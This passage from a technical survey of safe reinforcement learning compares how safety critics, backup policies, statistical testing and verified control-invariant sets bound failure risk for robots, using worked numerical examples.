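The method that used only average costs had by far the worst episodes on both tasks. Neither distributional critic did best overall. WCSAC kept costs very low on the navigation task by achieving nothing, but on Hopper its reward was four times that of BCPPO, with only slightly worse episodes. Hou and colleagues caution that their WCSAC results may reflect their own implementation and settings.

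Distributional critics and ensembles address different problems. A distributional critic represents randomness that appears in its data, such as wind gusts that sometimes push a drone off course. If the data contain no gusts, it predicts a narrow range of harmless outcomes, whereas the critics in an ensemble may disagree with each other. Hou and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Stachowicz and Levine that applies CVaR to an ensemble of distributional critics.

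### Avoiding unfamiliar states

A safety system can also treat unfamiliar states as dangerous. This would suit latent safety filters because their critics learn from a world model's predictions even where the model has no relevant data.

An engineer could train several world models and measure their disagreement $u(z,a)$ about what happens after action $a$ in latent state $z$. The violation function $h(z)$ then becomes

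$$\max\big(h(z),\; u(z,a) - u_{\max}\big),$$

which is positive if the state is a failure or the disagreement exceeds a limit $u_{\max}$. The reachability equation carries this warning back to earlier actions, just as it does with a crash. The robot would therefore stop before it reached a situation that its models could not predict, instead of noticing the problem once it was there.

Choosing $u_{\max}$ is difficult. The score of 0.75 for one of the removed regions in Hou and colleagues' test illustrates the trade-off, although it concerns cost critics, not world models. If disagreement follows a normal distribution with the same spread in familiar and unfamiliar states, a limit low enough to catch 90% of the unfamiliar states would also flag about 62% of the familiar ones, so a robot with this filter would avoid most familiar situations.

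Such a filter also misses errors that all the models share. If every model was trained on recordings of a dry floor, they may all wrongly predict that the robot will stop in time on a wet floor that looks the same on camera.

### The price of caution

Caution generally reduces reward. When Bharadhwaj and colleagues lowered the failure limit $\chi$, failures became rarer on every task, but the agents took longer to learn. They prove an upper bound on the slowdown, but with their settings it contains a constant of up to about 5,600, so it doesn't show that the slowdown is small.

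Overestimating danger can also stop learning. If the critic rates every action as too dangerous, an agent that must find an acceptable one never acts. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore limited the search to 100 draws. This keeps the agent acting, but only by letting it carry out actions that the critic has rated too dangerous.

Underestimates of risk eventually make the robot crash, so they are easier to discover than overestimates, which can be permanent. Suppose a charging post stands close to a wall, and a slow approach is safe, but the critic gives it a risk of 0.2, which is high enough for the filter to block it. The buffer then never records a safe approach. The conservative loss raises the risk score further, because the policy keeps proposing an action that the data do not contain. If a less useful action always has a lower score, the robot never learns that it could have reached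 the post.

Caution does not always reduce danger. Hou and colleagues trained BCPPO with and without its disagreement penalty for 500,000 steps. On a task where a robot pushes a box, the penalty lowered the cost of the worst episodes from 0.55 to 0.52, but the average return fell from 0.80 to 0.15. On a task with buttons, the penalty raised the return from 15.1 to 16.3 but also raised the cost of the worst episodes from 0.36 to 0.41. Results varied widely across the five runs, so some differences may be due to chance.

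## What can be guaranteed when the model or critic is imperfect

Training a critic to be cautious doesn't produce a usable guarantee. SQRL's theorem assumes an exact critic, and the bound for Conservative Safety Critics exceeds one at the method's own settings. Other results allow for error, but they require a limit on the critic's worst error, independent test runs, a trusted backup policy, or a model that covers every disturbance.

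### How a small risk per step adds up

A guarantee about single steps can be worth little over a whole run. If a robot fails with a probability of 0.1% at every step, the probability that it fails within 1,000 steps is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

At ten decisions per second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes. To keep the risk below 5% over an hour, the engineer would need a risk per step of about 1.4 in a million.

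The calculation assumes the same risk at every step. Suppose instead that the floor is wet in one episode out of ten, and the robot has a 1% risk per step on a wet floor and none on a dry one. The average risk per step is still 0.1%, but only about 10% of episodes end in failure, because almost every wet-floor episode fails and no dry-floor episode does. A filter's error rate per step therefore doesn't determine how often the robot fails.

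### A margin for the critic's worst error

The simplest guarantee comes from moving the threshold. A worst-violation critic normally accepts an action if its score $Q(s,a)$ is zero or less. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the true worst violation under the best avoiding behaviour, and suppose the critic's error is at most $\epsilon_Q$ for every state and action it scores. If the filter accepts only actions with $Q(s,a) \le -\epsilon_Q$, then

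$$Q^*(s,a) \le Q(s,a) + \epsilon_Q \le 0,$$

so every accepted action is truly safe. Li and colleagues prove this for Safe Score Matching, together with a version for states. A state is safe if the lowest score among the candidate actions is at most $-\epsilon_Q$. The method can check just a few candidates, because one safe action is enough to make the state safe.

Li and colleagues kept the threshold at zero in their experiments. An error of at most $\epsilon_Q$ can then wrongly let through only actions with a true value between 0 and $\epsilon_Q$. For the robot approaching a wall, with $\epsilon_Q = 0.3$ metres, such an action causes an overshoot of at most 0.3 metres, provided that the robot then stops as quickly as it can.

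The margin prevents these mistakes but also blocks some safe actions. If the robot is 2.5 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second, full braking stops it half a metre short, so the true value of full braking is −0.5. The critic may score it at −0.2, and a filter with a threshold of −0.3 then rejects it. The filter could reject every other action too, although the robot is still safe.

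An accepted action can lead to this kind of state, and Li and colleagues' result doesn't cover what to do there. Taking the lowest-scoring action is unreliable. If full braking has a true value of −0.1 and the critic scores it 0.3 too high, another action that overshoots the wall by almost half a metre could score lower. The filter therefore needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the critic's ranking.

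The error limit also has to cover the effect of the discount. For example, with a discount of 0.999 and labels of −1 and +1, an exact discounted critic gives a score of 0.81 instead of 1 to a state 100 steps before an unavoidable failure. This gap of 0.19 counts towards $\epsilon_Q$ even if the network has learned its target perfectly.

A low average error on test data doesn't guarantee that the critic's error is small in every state. If the average error over 100,000 test states is 0.01, the critic could be exact on 99,000 of them and wrong by 1 on the other 1,000. The policy and the filter both favour low scores, so they would tend to find the states where the critic underestimates the danger.

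The largest error in the test is more informative, but it covers only the states and actions tested. To bound the error between those points, the engineer would need to know how quickly both the critic and the true value can change, and would have to test points close enough together. The F-16 task has 16 state variables, so testing every combination of even ten values per variable would require 10^16 states.

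### Testing a finished policy

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, bound the share of starting states from which a finished policy fails. This is a weaker guarantee than a bound on the worst error, but engineers can check it. Lin and Bansal apply it to DeepReach, a toolbox that trains a neural network to approximate a reachability value function and derives a safety policy from it.

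The test starts with a set of states that the network rates as safe. The engineer draws $N$ states from this set independently at random, simulates the policy from each, and counts the failures, $k$. If the true share of failing states is $p$, the probability of seeing $k$ failures or fewer is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, p^i\,(1-p)^{N-i}.$$

The bound is the value of $p$ at which this sum falls to a small number $\beta$, and the confidence is $1-\beta$. With 1,000 runs, no failures and 95% confidence,

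$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.3\%.$$

If a policy completes 1,000 independent test runs without a failure, its failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. A policy with a higher failure rate would get through 1,000 runs without a failure less than 5% of the time. One failure in 1,000 runs raises the bound to about 0.5%, and five raise it to about 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million runs without a failure.

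Lin and Bansal derive this formula using both scenario optimisation and conformal prediction. Scenario optimisation imposes a requirement on a random sample of states instead of on all states, while conformal prediction uses held-out data to measure how reliable a predictor is. They prove that a common form of conformal prediction reduces to the scenario approach, so choosing one over the other provides no extra safety.

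The main example has three cars that move at constant speed and can only steer to avoid each other. An earlier version of the method required a set with no failures in the sample, so a few bad states could force the engineer to discard a large region. Allowing some failures lowered the certified safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% but enlarged the certified set by about 45%. With many runs, the bound is close to the observed failure rate. In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed, a rate of 0.020%, and the bound at 90% confidence was 0.021%.

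The same test can set a margin for a learned critic. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses it to correct the threshold so that, with the chosen confidence, at most a chosen share of the states beyond it are unsafe. An engineer can calculate this margin from data, unlike $\epsilon_Q$, but a small share of the states inside the set may still be unsafe.

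Trying many margins on test data weakens the guarantee. If an engineer tries 20 margins, each with a 5% chance of a misleading sample, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can be far above 5%. Lin and Bansal avoid this problem in practice by setting $\beta$ to $10^{-16}$. For a test without failures, this takes only about 12 times as many runs as 95% confidence does.

The test can show that a network is too inaccurate to be useful. On a simulated rocket landing with no-go zones, Lin and Bansal found no set that met their standard of 99.99% safety. They then retrained the network on the simulated outcomes, weighting errors on the dangerous side 1,000 times as heavily as errors on the cautious side. The retrained network had a sizeable set that met the standard.

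### When the test result stops applying

The 0.3% bound holds only for the tested policy in the test environment, with starting states drawn the same way as in the test. Even a small update can change the policy's actions in every state, so the old runs are no longer a sample of its behaviour. A policy that keeps learning would need a new test after every update.

Testing the safety policy alone doesn't show how safe the filtered system is, because the task policy leads the machine to different states before the filter intervenes. Fontanari and colleagues saw this with their filtered Hopper robot, which failed almost three times as often as its limit allowed. An engineer would have to test the complete system, including the task policy, the filter and the fallback.

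A change in the environment has the same effect, so a thousand successful runs on a dry floor provide no bound for a wet one. The runs are also simulated, so the bound holds for a real machine only if the simulator predicts success and failure correctly. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances and safe sets computed at runtime to future work.

The starting states matter because the 0.3% that fail may lie close together. If real missions start in that region more often than the test runs did, the failure rate rises. But if no region is more than ten times as common in real missions as in the test, the failure rate is at most 3%.

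The bound covers all the steps in a run, but the risk still builds up over repeated runs. At a failure rate of 0.3% per run, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs is 95%.

### A trusted backup policy

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, start from a policy that is already safe and limit how much riskier the learner can be. Their method, SAILR, needs a backup policy $\mu$ and an estimate $Q_\mu(s,a)$ of the discounted probability of failure if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows $\mu$. The backup takes over if

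$$Q_\mu(s,a) - Q_\mu(s,\mu) > \eta,$$

where $Q_\mu(s,\mu)$ is the estimated risk of following the backup immediately. The difference is a safety version of the advantage, and $\eta$ is the extra risk that the engineer accepts in one step.

If the backup has a risk of 0.02 in some state, the proposed action has a risk of 0.05, and $\eta$ is 0.01, the backup takes over because the difference of 0.03 exceeds $\eta$. In a state where the backup's risk is 0.9, a filter with a threshold of 0.1 would probably reject every action. SAILR still lets the agent take any action that is not much riskier than the backup, which is sensible because switching to the backup would barely reduce the risk.

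The backup policy only has to be safe from the states in which episodes start, and it can be bad at the task. If the estimate is exact and $\eta$ is zero, the agent never takes an action that is riskier than handing over to the backup. By induction, its total risk is no higher than if the backup had been in control from the start.

An imperfect estimate adds to this risk. Let $\sigma$ be the largest amount by which $Q_\mu(s,a)$ falls short of its own Bellman target, the discounted average of $Q_\mu(s',\mu)$. An accepted action can then raise the estimated risk of handing over by at most $\sigma + \eta$ per step. Adding up these increases with the discount gives the bound

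$$P_{\text{fail}} \le Q_\mu(s_0,\mu) + \frac{\sigma + \eta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $P_{\text{fail}}$ is the discounted probability of failure with the backup available.

Wagener and colleagues also show that if an estimate is within $e$ of an exact one everywhere, $\sigma$ is at most $(1+\gamma)e$. With a discount of 0.99 and an error of 0.001, the second term is about 0.2 even if $\eta$ is zero, which raises the bound for a backup with a 1% risk to about 21%. Even with a low-risk backup, the guarantee depends on the estimate's largest error, so to add no more than one percentage point, the error would have to stay below about 0.00005 for every state and action.

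Making the estimate pessimistic everywhere doesn't help. Suppose the critic assigns a risk of 0.99 to every action. This satisfies the condition with $\sigma = 0$, but all differences are zero, so SAILR's backup never takes over, although an ordinary threshold filter with the same critic would reject every action. The bound remains valid because it is also 0.99.

As with SQRL's critic, the discount also hides long-term risk, so a low discounted probability doesn't rule out failure in most long runs.

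### Taking the backup away

SAILR is also meant to produce a policy that is safe without the backup. Whenever the backup takes over during training, the learner's record of the episode ends with a penalty of −1, so the policy gains nothing from what the backup does next. If a safety layer is instead treated as part of the environment, a policy can keep earning reward by relying on its corrections.

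The bound for the policy on its own has an extra term, the gap between its return and the best possible return in this modified task. In the theorem, rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so with a discount of 0.99 the return can reach 100. A gap of 1 would be a good result for most learning algorithms, but it would add 1 to a bound on a probability, making the bound useless. To add only one percentage point, the policy's return would have to be within 0.01 of the best.

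The policy may also earn less than the best policy for the original task, because the backup keeps the learner away from some states. The loss is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted probability that the best policy would trigger an intervention, plus the same shortfall. If that probability is 5%, the interventions can reduce the return by up to 10 points out of 100.

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a point robot that earns reward for circling at speed but must stay within a smaller region, and on the two-legged HalfCheetah with a height limit on one of its links. On HalfCheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than CPO, a Lagrangian method and a version of that method with a conservative critic. After training, it performed about as well as CPO. They also tested both robots with biased models of the dynamics.

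Safety during training doesn't ensure safety afterwards. In one HalfCheetah experiment, a simple rule predicted the height of the link after the next action and intervened if it was too close to the limit. There were no violations in training, but the resulting policy was consistently unsafe without the backup. Wagener and colleagues think that the rule rejected every action in some states, so the learner couldn't avoid the penalty there, and reward from earlier steps could make it worthwhile to enter those states anyway. Rules that predicted several steps ahead led to policies that were safe without the backup.

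### Expanding from policies known to be safe

A trusted policy can also serve as a starting point instead of a fallback. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the engineer can supply at least one policy whose expected cost is within the limit. The method learns a model that predicts the next state and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. For every policy, it calculates the highest expected cost under any model that still fits the data. It adds a new policy to the safe set only if that policy is close enough to one whose highest expected cost is below the limit by a margin.

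The agent first runs the policies in the safe set that lead it to the most uncertain states. The new data rule out some of the models, which lowers the pessimistic cost estimates and lets the set grow. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent stops exploring and maximises reward.

The rule for adding policies allows only very small changes. Suppose episodes last 100 steps, each step costs at most 1, the standard deviation of the noise is 0.1, and the constants that describe how quickly the cost and the dynamics change are both 1. If a known policy is 5 units below the cost limit, a new policy's action at each step may differ from the known policy's by only about 0.00005.

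The guarantee covers learning as well as the final policy, but it limits the expected cost, so individual episodes can still exceed the limit. It also requires that, with high probability, the true dynamics stay within the model's uncertainty bounds for all states and actions throughout learning. The proof establishes this condition for Gaussian processes, a statistical model with an exact formula for its uncertainty, under assumptions about how smooth the dynamics are. A practical version uses neural networks instead. It learned from camera images with significantly fewer violations than other methods, but nobody has shown that its uncertainty estimates meet the condition.

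### Verified control-invariant sets

The strongest guarantee is that no safety violations occur at any step, during training or afterwards. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term "provably safe" for methods that achieve this. These methods check each action with a function that may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one.

The system checks an action by calculating every state it could lead to under any disturbance the model allows. It accepts the action only if all those states lie in a control-invariant set, which the engineer can compute in advance. Each of those states then has an acceptable action, so a system that starts inside the set can stay there forever. The risk at each step is zero, so risk does not accumulate over time.

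For example, suppose worn brakes deliver between 80% and 100% of the deceleration that the robot requests. In the worst case the robot needs $v^2/1.6$ metres to stop, so the verified set contains the states with $x \ge v^2/1.6$. At 3 metres from the wall and 2 metres per second, with one decision per second, a request to brake at strength $u$ leads in the worst case to a speed of $2 - 0.8u$ and a distance of $1 + 0.4u$. The filter accepts it if

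$$\frac{(2 - 0.8u)^2}{1.6} \le 1 + 0.4u,$$

which requires $u$ to be at least about 0.71. With perfect brakes, 0.44 was enough. The robot gives up some safe actions because it cannot tell how well its brakes will work.

If the brakes deliver only 70% of the deceleration used in the calculation, the filter can classify a state as safe when the robot cannot stop in time. For example, a robot 2.5 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second would hit it at about 0.7 metres per second, even under full braking.

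The model can be much simpler than the real machine as long as its range of predictions includes everything the machine might do, a property that Krasowski and colleagues call conformance. They say provably safe methods do not apply where no such model exists, so they classify Dalal and colleagues' safety layer and Recovery RL as probabilistic methods. The safety layer projects actions, as some provably safe methods do, but its learned model has no error bound that covers every state.

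Taking the disturbance limit from data brings back the statistical problem. Suppose an engineer records 1,000 independent disturbances and uses the largest as the limit. The chance that the next one exceeds it is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. Over the next 1,000 steps, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 50%, because the largest of all 2,000 is equally likely to fall in either half. The proof no longer applies once a disturbance exceeds the limit, though this doesn't always cause a failure. Adding a safety factor to the limit makes it less likely to be exceeded but shrinks the verified set.

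Even a correct proof may guarantee less than a layperson would expect. Engineers often prove only that their own machine will not cause a collision, because another driver can hit even a parked car.

### Choosing a replacement action

Once verification has identified the unsafe actions, the system has to select a verified one. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to do this. Projection takes the verified action closest to the one the policy proposed. Replacement takes any verified action, such as a random one or one from a backup controller. Masking lets the policy choose only among verified actions from the start.

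Projection usually needs a convex safe action set, meaning that every action between two safe actions is also safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* assumes convexity so that there is always a single closest safe action. If a drone can pass a pillar on either side but must not fly straight ahead, its safe action set is not convex. The engineer has to approximate it with a convex subset, which typically leaves only one of the two routes.

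Krasowski and colleagues compared the three options on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor, using precomputed control-invariant sets. All three kept the systems safe. Replacement, the simplest to build, performed best on average over five learning algorithms, and adding a penalty for each intervention improved the results further. The guarantee comes from the verification, so an engineer can choose between the options based on performance and computing time. When computing the whole set of safe actions takes too long, a backup controller may be the only practical choice.

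The table compares the guarantees. All except the statistical test require a condition to hold in every state that matters, and testing a sample of states cannot establish that it does.

| Approach | Assumption | Guarantee | Scope | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | independent runs under the conditions of later use | at most a given share of runs fails, with a chosen confidence | deployment of the tested policy | many runs, repeated after every change |
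| Margin on the critic | error of at most $\epsilon_Q$ for every state and action scored | every accepted action is safe | training and deployment | blocks some safe actions and needs a separate fallback |
| Advantage-based intervention | backup safe from the start, and a small error in its estimated risk everywhere | discounted failure probability close to the backup's | training; deployment without the backup only if the policy is almost optimal | lower reward where the best policy would trigger the backup |
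| Expanding a safe set | at least one safe policy, smooth dynamics and reliable uncertainty estimates | expected cost within the limit, with high probability | training and deployment | very small changes to the policy at first |
| Verified control-invariant set | start inside the set, and a model that covers every disturbance | no violation at any step | training and deployment | modelling work and a smaller choice of actions |
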